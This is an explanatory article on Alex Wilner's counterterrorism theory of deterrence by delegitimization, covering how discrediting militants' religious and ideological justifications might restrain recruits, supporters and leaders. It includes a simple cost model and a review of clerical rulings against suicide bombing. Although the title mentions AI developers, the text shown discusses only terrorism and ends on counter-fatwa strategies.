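# Deterrence by delegitimization: the counterterrorism theory, its evidence, and whether it could restrain AI developers

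## What is deterrence by delegitimization?

Deterrence by delegitimization is a theory in security studies about how to restrain people who use violence for a cause. Such people usually have a religious, ideological or moral justification for what they do, and the communities that shelter and fund them often share it. According to the theory, an opponent can restrain them by discrediting that justification, without armed threats or fortifications. The political scientist Alex Wilner set it out in *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011) as part of a larger argument that states can deter terrorists. Most later work on it concerns al-Qaida and similar groups.

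### Deterrence, compellence, punishment and denial

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect to gain or lose from acting. The target keeps the choice, which is why defeating an enemy outright does not count. Compellence means pressing someone to do something, or to stop something already under way. In the 1990s, for instance, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group at war with the Turkish state, operated from Syria. Turkey massed troops on the Syrian border and threatened to invade, and Syria expelled the PKK's leader, Abdullah Ocalan. That was compellence. If Turkey had made the same threat years earlier, to stop Syria from letting the group in, it would have been deterrence. (Writers on terrorism often say "deterrence" for both. By the time anyone tries to discredit a militant group's beliefs, the group has usually started killing, so much of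 what they discuss is strictly compellence.)

Since Glenn Snyder in 1961, strategists have distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens to harm something the other side values. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each held back from attacking because the other would have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Denial makes the act less likely to achieve its aim. Between 2000 and 2005, Palestinian groups sent suicide bombers into Israeli buses, cafés and markets, and Israel responded with guards at doors, checkpoints and barriers. By 2004, in Wilner's account, the bombers had few easy targets left, many blew themselves up outside or away from their intended targets, and the groups eventually used the tactic less. Israel was also killing the organisers of attacks in those years, so the decline cannot be attributed to these defences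 alone.

In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) describe deterrence as a kind of bargain in which the deterrer threatens harm if the target acts and offers a better outcome if the target refrains. For this to work, the target has to understand the threat, weigh costs against benefits, and believe both the threat and the offer.

### The claim that terrorists are undeterrable

After September 2001, when Osama bin Laden's network, al-Qaida, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, many people in Washington concluded that terrorists could not meet those conditions. The National Security Strategy that President George W. Bush issued in 2002 included the sentence "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy." Wilner opens the 2011 article with a blunter statement from Bush (2006), *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy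 in West Point*. Bush said that terrorists, unlike the Soviet Union, "have no borders to protect or capital to defend. They cannot be deterred". In the speech, that last sentence continues "but they will be defeated."

There were three main arguments for this. Terrorists hold no territory, so a state has no "return address" to retaliate against. Some are willing to die, which seems to leave nothing to threaten them with. They also have religious certainty, and a person who expects an attack to earn them paradise may not weigh its costs in the ordinary way, or may see death as a gain.

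Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, adds two less familiar difficulties. Terrorists often want the state to retaliate, because the civilians it kills by accident bring them recruits. The United States also meant to eradicate al-Qaida rather than coexist with it, so al-Qaida had little to gain by holding back. This second difficulty is probably harder to answer than the more famous ones. Wilner concedes that deterrence fails if a group expects American forces to hunt it down whatever it does, because the group then fares no worse by acting than by refraining.

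Scholars who disagreed with the sceptics made two different replies. The first was that the September 2001 attacks had not tested deterrence. According to Wilner, the United States had never made a credible threat against al-Qaida, and bin Laden had seen it withdraw from Lebanon and Somalia and respond weakly to the 1998 embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania. He seems to have expected a limited reaction to the attacks. Abu al-Walid al-Masri, a leading al-Qaida theoretician, later called him a "catastrophic leader" for misjudging what the Americans would do. If this is right, ordinary threats of punishment could still deter terrorists, and no new kind of deterrence is needed.

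The other reply, which leads to delegitimization, is that a terrorist group has members in many roles. Suicide bombers are a small part of it, and Fisher notes that its financiers, recruiters, leaders and religious figures may have more to lose. So researchers began to list what these people value besides territory and their own lives. Wilner's list includes publicity, success in operations, trust and camaraderie, popular sympathy, religious legitimacy, prestige, safe havens and money. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024), a review of this literature, gives a similar list. Sin concludes that where a group depends on the public's support, an information campaign that damages its standing with that public may influence its decisions more than a threat of force would.

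Trager and Zagorcheva preferred to put a group's political aims at risk, rather than popular sympathy for it or its religious standing. In the southern Philippines, they recommended granting the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group, some of what it wanted and threatening to take it back if the group worked with al-Qaida. Fisher thought deterring terrorists was possible in theory but would require threats, such as nuclear retaliation or killing terrorists' relatives, that the United States would not and should not carry out. Because that objection concerns punishment, it has much less force against trying to ruin a group's reputation among its own supporters, which is part of the appeal of Wilner's proposal.

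### Some groups and terms

Al-Qaida and Islamic State are jihadist groups, meaning that their members regard armed struggle against the enemies of Islam as a present religious duty. Al-Qaida began as a fairly conventional hierarchy. Jerry Long, who studies its ideology and later worked with Wilner, wrote in a report on its strategic culture that the name had come to cover many organisations that shared a religious narrative but varied in their autonomy. Islamic State grew out of al-Qaida's branch in Iraq, which the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi led until his death in 2006. It broke with al-Qaida and in 2014 declared a caliphate, a state under a single Muslim ruler, over parts of Iraq and Syria.

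A clerical ruling, or fatwa, is a legal opinion by a Muslim scholar, and it binds only those who accept that scholar's authority. Militants need such opinions because Islamic law appears to forbid much of what they do. It prohibits suicide, for example, so they call a suicide attack a "martyrdom operation" and cite rulings that justify it. They justify killing other Muslims through takfir, the act of declaring a Muslim to be an unbeliever. In May 2004, gunmen attacking a housing compound in Khobar, Saudi Arabia, had to fight past Saudi guards, whom their commander later called "idolatrous dogs". Long, in *From Gilgamesh to Fatwas*, takes this as a sign that the attackers no longer considered the guards Muslims.

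### Wilner's definition and his three levers

Wilner organizes the 2011 article around three targets: what terrorists value (punishment), what they want (denial), and what they believe (delegitimization). Delegitimization, as Wilner defines it, aims to lower an adversary's chance of reaching his goals by "attacking the legitimacy of the beliefs that inform his behavior". Legitimacy here means that a given audience regards an act or actor as rightful by its own standards, so condemnation from a government the audience despises may do nothing, or may help the group. Wilner has in mind both people who take part in violence or are considering it and the religious and social circles that help them. How a loss of legitimacy would change what a group does, and whether the result is really deterrence, are disputed.

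Wilner names three levers: popular support, religious debate and strategic culture.

Delegitimization can reduce popular support for militants by drawing on revulsion at particular acts. In 2005, after Zarqawi organised bombings in Amman that killed more than 60 people, most of them Muslim Jordanians, residents of his home town called for his death. Wilner advises governments to publicise such damage and to encourage condemnation from within the militants' own community.

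Religious debate is possible because the sources militants cite also contain rules against what they do. Wilner, following the historian Bernard Lewis, points out that Islamic law regulates warfare in some detail. For example, it requires fighters to give fair warning before hostilities and to avoid killing women and children. Critics used these rules against bin Laden soon after September 2001. A militant who claims to fight for Islam cannot easily dismiss an argument from Islamic law as irrelevant, so he has to answer it or find a scholar who will.

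Strategic culture is the set of shared beliefs that shapes a group's choices, including which weapons and targets its members regard as acceptable. It overlaps with the religious lever. As Long put it in a passage that Wilner quotes, bin Laden was "not free to give just any interpretation" of the religious texts, because he would have lost his standing. Wilner suggests that outsiders can find and reinforce limits that a group already observes. His example is Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, which has bombed civilians without apparent hesitation. One of its leaders, Abu Shannab, nevertheless said that the use of poison was contrary to Islamic teachings. Wilner takes this as evidence of a real restraint on chemical weapons. The evidence is fairly thin, since an official might say the same thing if the group merely lacked the means or feared the Israeli response. But the example shows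 that delegitimization would count as a success if it kept a group from using one kind of weapon, even if the group remained violent.

### Al-Qaida's overarching story

Three years later, Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, turned from separate justifications to the story that connects them, which they call a metanarrative. Wilner (2024) writes in *Deterrence by De-legitimization in the Information Environment* that they thought this story gave al-Qaida's followers an identity, attracted recruits, made the violence look clean to a wider audience, and provided a way to interpret history and the news.

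Long's essay, *From Gilgamesh to Fatwas*, summarises the story al-Qaida tells. In it, Muhammad and his companions followed the path of God and fought the enemies around them without fear of death, and Muslims today are under the same kind of attack and must respond the same way. Long notes that al-Qaida's leaders almost never described their attacks as unprovoked. They also divided the world into true Muslims and everyone else, leaving out the Quran's intermediate category for other monotheists, "people of the book". Some of their statements borrowed from early Islamic history. After September 2001 an al-Qaida spokesman boasted of young Muslims "eager to die, just as the Americans are eager to live". This sounded bizarre to a Western audience, but Muslims who knew the history would have recognised the challenge that the commander Khalid ibn al-Walid sent to a larger Persian army in 634. The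 subtitle of the 2014 article, *Defeating an "Army Whose Men Love Death"*, alludes to the same challenge.

Challenging the story matters because someone can accept a ruling that suicide bombing is a sin but still believe that the West is besieging Islam, and may then fight by other means. An analysis published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point summarises the al-Qaida story as a choice between surrendering and fighting, and recommends offering Muslims a "third way". Long and Wilner proposed attacking the story with the same logic, language and cultural references that al-Qaida used to tell it. They argued that leaders would have reason to care, because the organisation loses adherents if the story stops being credible. "Fear of narrative collapse", they wrote, "might manipulate some militant leaders".

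### Beyond jihadist groups

Most of this literature concerns jihadists, largely because of when scholars wrote it. Sin dates the study of deterring terrorism to the aftermath of September 2001, when governments wanted advice about al-Qaida. Jihadists are also unusually convenient to study because they publish their justifications at length and in legal form, citing texts and authorities that other Muslims can dispute. A researcher can therefore see exactly which belief an opponent is attacking. The subject has now largely merged with the study of counter-narratives, which are messages that dispute the story an extremist group tells. *Legitimisation and Delegitimisation of Terrorism* (2026), a bibliography in the journal *Perspectives on Terrorism*, places it in that field.

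The definition also covers secular justifications. Wilner wrote from the start about political and ideological rationales as well as religious ones. For example, an opponent could attack a nationalist militia's claim to protect its own people by publicising how many of them the militia has killed. Even where jihadists are active, recruiters do not always appeal to doctrine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The War on Terrorism* (2026) reports that terrorist groups in Africa now recruit with narratives of community, safety and security.

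In the 2024 chapter, Wilner applied the idea outside counterterrorism, to information warfare, where the adversary may be a state that spreads disinformation. Governments could agree on norms of conduct online, so that a state that broke them would damage its reputation. They could discredit particular leaders, for instance by publicising the offshore wealth of an autocrat who claims to oppose corruption. Or they could make their own citizens harder to fool. Wilner illustrates this last approach with an example from the Dutch scholars Cees van Doorn and Theo Brinkel, the public trial over the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which opened in the Netherlands in 2020. They thought every detail revealed in court would discredit the alternative accounts that Russian actors had spread.

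This is quite different from the 2011 definition, because the trial may have protected a Dutch audience from a false story but did not need to change what anyone in Russia believed to be right. Wilner calls the whole exercise speculative and admits that the concept is "still rather fuzzy". The chapter's inventory of the empirical research on deterrence by delegitimization has three entries: the 2014 study of al-Qaida, a 2017 study of radicalization by Christina van Kuijck, and van Doorn and Brinkel's work on Flight 17.

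## How could attacking a justification restrain a violent group?

Between a public argument about one bombing and a decision not to carry out the next, several things have to happen:

1. Someone disputes the justification for the violence.
2. An audience hears the argument and believes it.
3. That audience withdraws something the violence depends on, such as money, silence or its own willingness to take part.
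4. The person who decides on the violence notices the loss, or sees it coming.
5. That person acts differently as a result.

The chain fails if any step fails. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the whole chain would succeed only about a third of the time.

The first step depends largely on who is speaking. Fenstermacher (2011), in *Countering Violent Extremism*, a collection of papers for the US military, advises that someone without credibility should not deliver the message. Governments often do better to support critics who already know the group's history, ideology and culture. Even a credible critic can choose an unhelpful subject. In the foreword to the collection's 2015 edition, Lieutenant General John Shanahan warns that debates about how to interpret doctrine end in an unproductive "he says/he says" conversation. This fairly directly challenges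 Wilner's hopes for religious debate.

The second step raises the question of whether people act on the justification at all. Fenstermacher reports that research suggests ideology is a "framing device" that people use to rationalise their actions as well as to motivate them. If a man joined a militia to avenge his brother and adopted its doctrine afterwards, refuting the doctrine leaves his motive intact.

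Wilner's own article, *Deterring the Undeterrable*, contains a version of this objection. To show that terrorists are rational, it cites the scholar Fawaz Gerges's view that religion is a jihadist's "tool for political mobilization", and that jihadists are motivated more by power than by conviction. If so, it is not obvious why a jihadist leader would care about losing a religious argument. He would probably care because religion stops working as a tool once the people it mobilised no longer believe, so even an entirely cynical leader could lose support.

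The chain works differently depending on whose conduct the deterrer wants to change. Fenstermacher treats a violent group as a system and recommends separate measures for its foot soldiers, supporters and leaders.

### The recruit

An argument can restrain a recruit directly, because the recruit who hears it also decides whether to act. Wilner's example is the suicide bomber. Members of the medieval sect known as the Assassins were willing to be killed by their enemies, whereas suicide bombers kill themselves, which Islamic law treats as a sin. *Deterring the Undeterrable* suggests that making potential bombers aware of this difference might deter some of them.

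This is an odd kind of deterrence because the penalty comes from God, and no government can impose or withhold it. The critic only persuades the recruit that the penalty exists. But the threat of divine punishment does answer the sceptics' argument about people who expect to go to paradise, because someone who believes in paradise usually believes in damnation too, and may fear it more than a non-believer fears prison.

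The critic may be able to restrain a recruit by raising doubt, without winning the argument. A recruit who thinks damnation would be as bad as paradise would be good has a reason to hold back once the attack seems more likely to be a sin than a martyrdom. If he dreads damnation more than he longs for paradise, less doubt is enough. But a recruiter can find another scholar who approves of the attack, and a recruit who already wants to fight can choose whom to believe.

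Shame can deter a recruit without any appeal to doctrine. A recruit who expects the neighbours to honour his family may reconsider if he comes to think they will shun the family instead. This depends on the neighbours' opinions, and the recruit only has to know what those are.

Timing probably matters for both. A person hears relatives, teachers and rival preachers before joining, but inside a cell he hears mostly his comrades, and leaving may be dangerous even if he changes his mind. But members do waver. Wilner quotes the terrorism scholar Christopher Harmon's observation that strong motives for joining a group do not always turn into "certainty about staying".

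### The supporter

Sin breaks terrorism down into recruitment, financing, training, weapons acquisition, planning and execution, so that a government can look for the parts most open to pressure. People outside the group contribute to several of these, and some risk much more than others by stopping. A donor abroad can stop sending money without anyone knowing. A family that shelters fighters may face retaliation if it turns them out. People who have kept quiet about the group can be killed for informing on it. An argument that all these people found equally convincing might therefore reduce donations sharply but produce hardly any informants.

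Some people support a militant group because they fear it, it pays them, or a relative belongs to it, and none of these reasons depends on a cleric's opinion. Wilner tends to skip over this. *Deterring the Undeterrable* claims that when Islamist organisations lose their religious justification, "their support is eliminated", which is too strong.

Supporters also have two roles in the theory. A government may want to deter them from giving money, and the prospect of losing that money puts pressure on the group's leader. This pressure resembles what Sin calls triadic or indirect deterrence, in which a state leans on a third party who can influence the group. In Sin's example, the United States tells Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for attacks by Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran supports, and Iran then restrains Hezbollah. In delegitimization, the third party is a sympathetic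 public, which has to be persuaded rather than threatened. This is considerably harder to direct, because the public will usually withdraw its help only if it has actually changed its mind, whereas Iran's leaders can restrain Hezbollah without thinking that it has done anything wrong.

### The leader

A leader needs recruits and supporters and can fear losing both. Long and Wilner wrote, in a passage repeated in Wilner's 2024 chapter, that al-Qaida loses when its audience judges its terrorism to be "mere thuggery, intimidation, and baseless murder". For deterrence in the strict sense, the leader must predict that judgement before the attack but need not agree with it. If the leader learns of it only afterwards, the pressure can affect only what the group does next.

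Wilner's main example is Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, who rebuked Zarqawi for brutality in Iraq that was alienating the Muslims whose support al-Qaida relied on. The case shows the first four steps of the chain, from people being appalled to a senior leader noticing that their support was at risk. But Zawahiri was not the one ordering the attacks. *Deterring the Undeterrable* acknowledges this as a general difficulty with decentralised groups, since it is unclear whom a state should address and how much that person controls the violence.

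Leaders can also respond to criticism by arguing back, without restraining anyone. *Deterring the Undeterrable* reports that by 2008 al-Qaida was spending half its airtime defending its legitimacy. This is decent evidence that its leaders had noticed the criticism and thought it could hurt them, but not that they ordered fewer attacks.

### A simple model of the leader's choice

Suppose a leader is deciding whether to carry out one attack. Let:

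- p be the chance that the attack succeeds,
- B the benefit to the group if it does,
- R the harm the leader expects from reprisals,
- L the value of the popular support at stake,
- q the share of that support the group loses if it attacks, and
- q0 the share it loses even if it does not attack.

If the leader attacks, the expected result is pB − R − qL. If the leader holds back, the result is −q0L. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

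(q − q0)L > pB − R

The left side is the extra support the group loses by attacking. The right side is what the attack would be worth if nobody's opinion of the group changed.

This example uses invented numbers: p = 0.6, B = 10, R = 2 and L = 12. The right side is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. The extra loss of support must be worth more than 4, and all the support is worth 12, so q − q0 must exceed one third. Four cases, also invented, show what the leader would do.

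| Supporters' reaction | q0 | q | Extra loss, (q − q0)L | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half leave, but only if the group attacks | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | Holds back |
| A quarter leave, but only if the group attacks | 0 | 0.25 | 3 | Attacks |
| Half are leaving anyway, and an attack drives away a further fifth | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | Attacks |
| Four fifths leave whatever the group does | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Attacks |

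The size of L matters as much as supporters' reaction. If a group lives on smuggling or a foreign government's money, public support might be worth only 3 to it, so the leader would attack even if every supporter left. L can also differ between people in the same organisation. Suppose a local commander gets the full benefit of an attack but feels only a third of the damage to the organisation's reputation, so that L is 4 for him. To deter him, q − q0 would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Something like this may explain why Zawahiri worried more about the killings in Iraq than Zarqawi did.

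The model omits several things that would make deterrence harder. A group may get much of the benefit even when an attack fails. Wilner points out that al-Qaida plotted against aircraft in 2006, 2009 and 2010, although aircraft are among the best protected targets. In 2008 gunmen linked to al-Qaida attacked the heavily guarded US consulate in Istanbul, and three of the four died outside the entrance. The analyst Ihsan Bal thought the gunmen had chosen the consulate for the attention it would bring. R may be small or even negative if the state's reprisals kill civilians and bring the group recruits, as Fisher argued. Similarly, q can be negative because some supporters may admire the attack. A leader with a divided audience could therefore lose moderates but gain enough militants to benefit overall.

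### Condemnation has to depend on conduct

The last row of the table is the important one for the theory. The group in that row has lost four fifths of its support, but it would have lost the same amount by holding back, so the condemnation gives its leader no reason to refrain.

Unconditional condemnation can also weaken the deterrent effect of conditional condemnation, because a group cannot lose more than all of its support. This means q is at most 1. In the worked example, once q0 reaches two thirds, q − q0 cannot exceed one third, and no public reaction would deter the group from attacking.

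Wilner conceded that military force has the same problem when a group expects to be hunted whatever it does. *Cross Domain Deterrence and Hybrid Conflict* (Sweijs and Zilincik, 2019) lists three requirements for deterrence: a clear demand, a credible threat and a credible assurance of some benefit from refraining. The paper is about conflict between states, and all three requirements are difficult to meet when the threat is a loss of legitimacy.

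A cleric who calls a group's members deviants has not demanded that they stop doing anything in particular. If the cleric condemns bombing markets, they know what they would have to stop doing to avoid the condemnation. A ruling that suicide attacks are a sin likewise gives a potential recruit a reason not to carry one out, but that reason disappears if the cleric rules that every sympathiser is already damned.

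The public outrage after the Amman bombings was credible because no government had to organise it. For the same reason, no government could have promised Zarqawi that it would fade if he stopped. A state can call off an air strike or lift a sanction, but it cannot make bereaved families forgive. This suggests that in deterrence by delegitimization, the threat of outrage will often be more believable than the assurance that it will end if the group stops. The strategy probably works best on a group that still has much of its reputation left and can keep it just by holding back.

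Sweijs and Zilincik add that the deterrer must be able to attribute the act to someone. Here, the supporters need to know who was responsible. If a group can leave a massacre unclaimed, or blame it on the government, q may stay low even if everyone agrees the massacre was wrong.

Unconditional condemnation can still be useful. It can leave a group short of money, hiding places and competent recruits, so that its attacks fail more often. In the worked example, if p fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the attack would be worth nothing to the leader even with q equal to q0. But the group would then be holding back because it had become weaker, and scholars disagree about whether to call that deterrence.

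### Is it punishment, denial or something else?

In a 2021 chapter on denial in counterterrorism, John Sawyer distinguishes discrediting an act from discrediting whoever carries it out. Discrediting an ideology, a leader or an organisation follows an "offensive logic" that aims to weaken the enemy, while discrediting a particular behaviour, such as killing civilians, aims to influence a choice. Wilner's 2024 chapter quotes Sawyer's two examples. Saying that al-Qaida perverts Islamic doctrine aims to shrink its pool of recruits generally, while publicising the number of Muslims it has killed aims to push it away from indiscriminate violence.

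The model supports this distinction, because criticism of al-Qaida as such raises q and q0 together, while criticism of a type of attack mainly raises q. By Sawyer's standard, Wilner's 2011 proposal to publicise the damage done by particular attacks is deterrence, but Long and Wilner's 2014 proposal to break down al-Qaida's whole story looks more like an attempt to defeat the group. Sawyer concedes that the two are hard to separate in practice, because what people think of an act affects what they think of the group. After the Amman bombing, for instance, Jordanians condemned the attack and also thought worse of Zarqawi.

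Other scholars accept that delegitimization can deter but deny that it is a new kind of deterrence. Van Kuijck argues that it threatens an adversary by "taking away their (potential) support", when friendly and neutral audiences no longer consent to the group or recognise it. In a 2024 chapter, Wilner classes this as a form of denial. Janice Gross Stein and Ron Levi, who approach the subject from criminology, also put delegitimization among the "deterrence-by-denial strategies", although they emphasise social sanctions, which seem more like punishment.

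Sweijs and Zilincik (2021) write that norms of behaviour can help to deter potential violators by confronting them with "social costs", and Wilner reads this as linking delegitimization to punishment. Sweijs and Zilincik's 2019 paper describes a similar proposal by the analyst James Lewis, who wanted states to stigmatise certain forms of attack in space and cyberspace. Lewis's proposal would meet Sawyer's test, since the stigma would apply to the form of attack whichever state used it.

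Scholars disagree about what denial means. Lupovici (2023), in *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, argues that the term covers many different practices and overlaps with punishment. Sweijs and Zilincik, in *Beyond Deterrence*, call Western thinking about denial "conceptually muddled" and define it as frustrating an adversary's military power. Under that narrower definition, persuading villagers to disown a militia would count as denial only if it made the militia fight less well.

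Wilner's first reply is about deterrence in general. In 2002 Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had said that deterrence was "the wrong concept" for terrorism and recommended a broader idea of influence. *Deterring the Undeterrable* calls their distinction "a little disingenuous", on the grounds that all deterrence is influence. Wilner also cites scholars who had argued that deterrence should include rewards as well as threats. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to exclude delegitimization. But so broad a definition makes it hard to say what would not be deterrence. It would include a government, or a football coach, persuading a teenager not to join a militia.

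The other reply is that delegitimization is a third branch of deterrence. It targets "ideas, emotions, and desires", while punishment and denial threaten pain and loss in the physical world or in cyberspace. In a 2024 chapter, Wilner still defends this as the original intention, but grants that the critics have made "a strong case" and says it is not yet clear how delegitimization relates to punishment and denial. Wilner sees the disagreement as a sign of a growing field and calls for much more testing.

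Each side seems to be describing a different term in the model. Supporters' disapproval hurts the leader through the term (q − q0)L, which is the social harm that resembles punishment. Denial is the fall in p when losing supporters' help makes attacks more likely to fail. Wilner's third branch corresponds to a change in B, because a recruit who comes to see an attack as murder no longer regards its success as a benefit.

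If so, the case for a separate branch is much stronger for recruits than for leaders. A recruit who changes his mind about martyrdom has neither suffered a loss nor met an obstacle, whereas a leader who holds back to keep his donors has not changed his beliefs. Wilner's own 2011 list of what terrorists value includes popular sympathy and religious legitimacy, so threatening to take these from a leader is hard to distinguish from ordinary deterrence by punishment.

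The distinction between the three routes matters because they require different things. Social cost works only if condemnation depends on what the group does. Denial can work without that condition, but only if supporters' help affects whether attacks succeed. A change of belief requires persuading the recruit himself, and the wider public's opinion may hardly matter for that.

### Stopping a tactic and stopping terrorism

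Sin argues that anyone trying to deter terrorism should first decide whether to deter it as a tactic or as a strategy. Deterring it as a tactic means getting a group to give up a particular kind of attack or target. Deterring it as a strategy means getting the group to stop relying on terrorism altogether, and preferably turn to non-violent methods.

The two are easy for an outside observer to confuse because the same measure can serve either. In Sin's example, a drone strike that kills a group's bomb-maker may lead the group to switch from bombs to small arms, while one that kills a hardline leader who insisted on violence may lead the remaining leaders to consider a different course. Likewise, a campaign against the killing of civilians could be an attempt to change a militia's targets or a first step towards ending its war, and the campaigners may not have decided which.

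Condemnation is likely to be much better at changing a group's tactics than at ending its violence. In the worked example, suppose the leader could attack soldiers instead of civilians, which would be worth 3 to the group and draw no objection from supporters. Bombing civilians is worth 4, minus the support it loses. The leader will switch to soldiers once that loss exceeds 1, or one twelfth of the group's support. Without the option of attacking soldiers, it took a loss of one third to stop the bombing. To end the violence, supporters would have to condemn attacks on soldiers too, and withdraw more than a quarter of their support over them.

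Sin recognises that a group that gives up terrorism might turn to "pure insurgency", meaning attacks on legitimate military targets only. Physical defences can have a similar effect. START (2012), the terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, reviewed studies of increased airport security and concluded that such measures often shift the target or tactic without reducing a group's overall violence. A shift from markets to army posts would still be worthwhile because fewer civilians would die. But a government that counted only market bombings would overestimate what its campaign had achieved.

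For deterring terrorism as a strategy, Sin recommends combining several incentives with a hint of punishment, so that the group can see an alternative that is better by its own standards. The incentives raise the value of holding back. If an amnesty or a role in politics made holding back worth 2 in the worked example, the leader would be deterred if the bombing lost the group more than one sixth of its support, instead of one third. Delegitimization does not supply that alternative, so someone has to offer it separately. The governments most eager to discredit a group are often the least willing to do so.

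### What would count as evidence?

When deterrence fails, researchers can study the attack, but successes "leave few if any behavioural traces", as Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein write in a passage quoted in *Deterring the Undeterrable*. To show that condemnation prevented an attack, a researcher would have to establish that a group intended to carry it out and was able to, that it decided not to, and that it made this decision because it expected to lose support. Governments rarely know with confidence that a group had both the intent and the ability.

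Even when an attack is known to have been cancelled, the reason may not be a moral one. According to George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, al-Qaida had organised a cyanide attack in New York and Zawahiri called it off. Wilner cites this as an example of norms restraining terrorists. But Tenet said Zawahiri cancelled the attack because it "was not sufficiently inspiring" for al-Qaida's ambitions and might have humiliated the organisation. Zawahiri seems to have thought the plan was too small, which in the model is a low value of B, and there is no sign that he feared anyone's moral disapproval.

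Wilner advises researchers to start from the group's own declarations and doctrine, then look for changes in its capability, motivation and tactics that follow a specific deterrent. Examples are changes in its recruitment and weapons, how often it attacks, and whether it carries out its threats. This is sensible, but most of these measures would also change if the police had arrested key members. Three kinds of evidence are more useful because they can help separate a loss of legitimacy from other causes.

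Internal letters are the most direct evidence of a group's motives, since a leader writing privately to a subordinate may give the actual reason for an order. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a group that wants to look principled will claim to spare civilians whether or not it does. But leaders posture to their subordinates too, and the governments that capture the letters decide which ones to release. A letter urging restraint also shows only that the leader foresaw a loss, so researchers still have to check whether anyone obeyed.

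A change in targets can show that a group's conduct has changed, but groups also change targets when guards and barriers appear. The evidence would be most persuasive if a group stopped attacking a type of target after public condemnation, even though that target had become no harder to attack. For example, if a militia stopped bombing unguarded markets soon after an outcry over a market bombing but kept bombing guarded police stations, denial would be a poor explanation. If the market bombings resumed when the outcry died down, that would further suggest that condemnation had restrained the group.

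Randomised trials are the best way to rule out other causes. Researchers show a message to some people, chosen at random, and compare them with others who did not see it, so any difference beyond chance is due to the message. But most participants will never have considered joining a militant group, and they usually report only opinions. A trial could go further and record, for example, whether people give money to a cause after seeing it criticised. That would test whether an audience believes a message and withdraws support because of it. A trial could not test how a militant leader responds to losing supporters, because researchers cannot choose leaders at random and take their supporters away.

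## Do clerical rulings against suicide bombing change opinions or attacks?

A militant group may need a cleric's ruling to reassure a devout recruit that a suicide bombing would make him a martyr rather than damn him. His relatives and the group's donors may need that reassurance too.

Religious justifications seem to influence opinion. In an experiment with 8,000 Christian, Muslim and Jewish believers in seven countries, people who read passages of their own scripture endorsing violence became more supportive of religious violence. The effect was especially large among fundamentalists. In Pakistan, Fair, Malhotra and Shapiro found that neither religious practice nor support for political Islam predicted support for militant groups. Support was higher among people who believed both that jihad is an armed struggle and that individuals may wage it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests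 that clerics who oppose militants should dispute these beliefs about jihad and need not make people less religious.

### The legal dispute

Scholars debate whether suicide bombing is lawful given how the bomber dies, whom he kills and who authorised the war. An attack that fails on any of these points is unlawful, so the militants' scholars have to justify it on all three.

Critics argue that Islam forbids the bomber to kill himself, citing the Quran's command "do not kill yourselves" and sayings of Muhammad that suicides are punished in hell. Defenders reply that suicide means killing oneself out of despair, whereas the bomber gives up his life to harm an enemy. They compare him to early Muslims whom tradition honours for charging alone into enemy ranks, expecting to die. Critics answer that some of these fighters survived and that the enemy killed the rest.

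Some scholars have approved of suicide attacks only in particular circumstances. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian cleric with a large television audience, defended Palestinian bombings, arguing that the Palestinians had no other effective weapon. He later withdrew his approval, saying that they now had other means.

The rules on whom a fighter may kill are stricter. *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda* (Kamolnick, 2012) lists women, children, the elderly and scholars among those whom Islamic law protects, even when they are not Muslims. To get around these rules, militants cite, among other arguments, a medieval doctrine about human shields, which in some conditions allowed Muslim armies to attack an enemy sheltering behind Muslim captives. Al-Qaida has stretched it to cover Muslims who happen to be near a bomb. Kamolnick says the conditions for killing a Muslim under this doctrine are almost never met.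 Bin Laden also argued that American civilians were legitimate targets because they elect and fund their government. Kamolnick replies that Islamic law distinguishes people by faith and has no precedent for killing them because of their nationality.

Who may declare war depends on whether the war is offensive or defensive. An offensive jihad is a duty of the Muslim community as a whole, only a legitimate ruler can declare it, and anyone who joins needs permission from his parents and creditors. A defensive jihad is each believer's own duty and generally requires no such permission. This gives al-Qaida a legal reason as well as an emotional one to describe its attacks as defence. If the listener accepts that description, much of the argument about rulers and parents becomes irrelevant. Critics then have to argue that defenders must also weigh their chances of success, and that the law allows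 them to make a truce or emigrate instead.

### Two ways of arguing against the militants

Muhammad Tahir-ul-Qadri, a Pakistani scholar who leads an international religious movement, released a ruling against terrorism in London in March 2010 that runs to 600 pages in Urdu. Qadri rejected every "excuse" for terrorism, including foreign occupation and other injustices, and declared that terrorism amounts to unbelief. Al-Azhar University in Cairo, one of the most prestigious institutions in Sunni Islam, endorsed the ruling.

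Qadri's ruling is clear, easy to quote, and leaves militants no loophole. But he probably had little authority with the people most likely to become bombers. He belongs to the Barelvi movement, which venerates saints and their shrines, while the Pakistani Taliban come mostly from the rival Deobandi movement, many of whose members regard such practices as corrupt. Senior British police and intelligence officials attended the launch, and a British broadcaster asked whether the government was behind the ruling. The ruling also awkwardly opposes takfir, the practice of declaring other Muslims unbelievers, by declaring that terrorists have left the faith.

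Kamolnick, an American sociologist writing for the US Army War College, recommends almost the reverse. He says critics should start from the premise that military jihad is a binding duty, and then show that al-Qaida has broken the rules for waging it. Noman Benotman, a former Libyan militant whom Kamolnick quotes, said critics must begin by accepting "that jihad is legitimate, otherwise no one will listen". Many of the arguments come from militants who renounced violence in prison.

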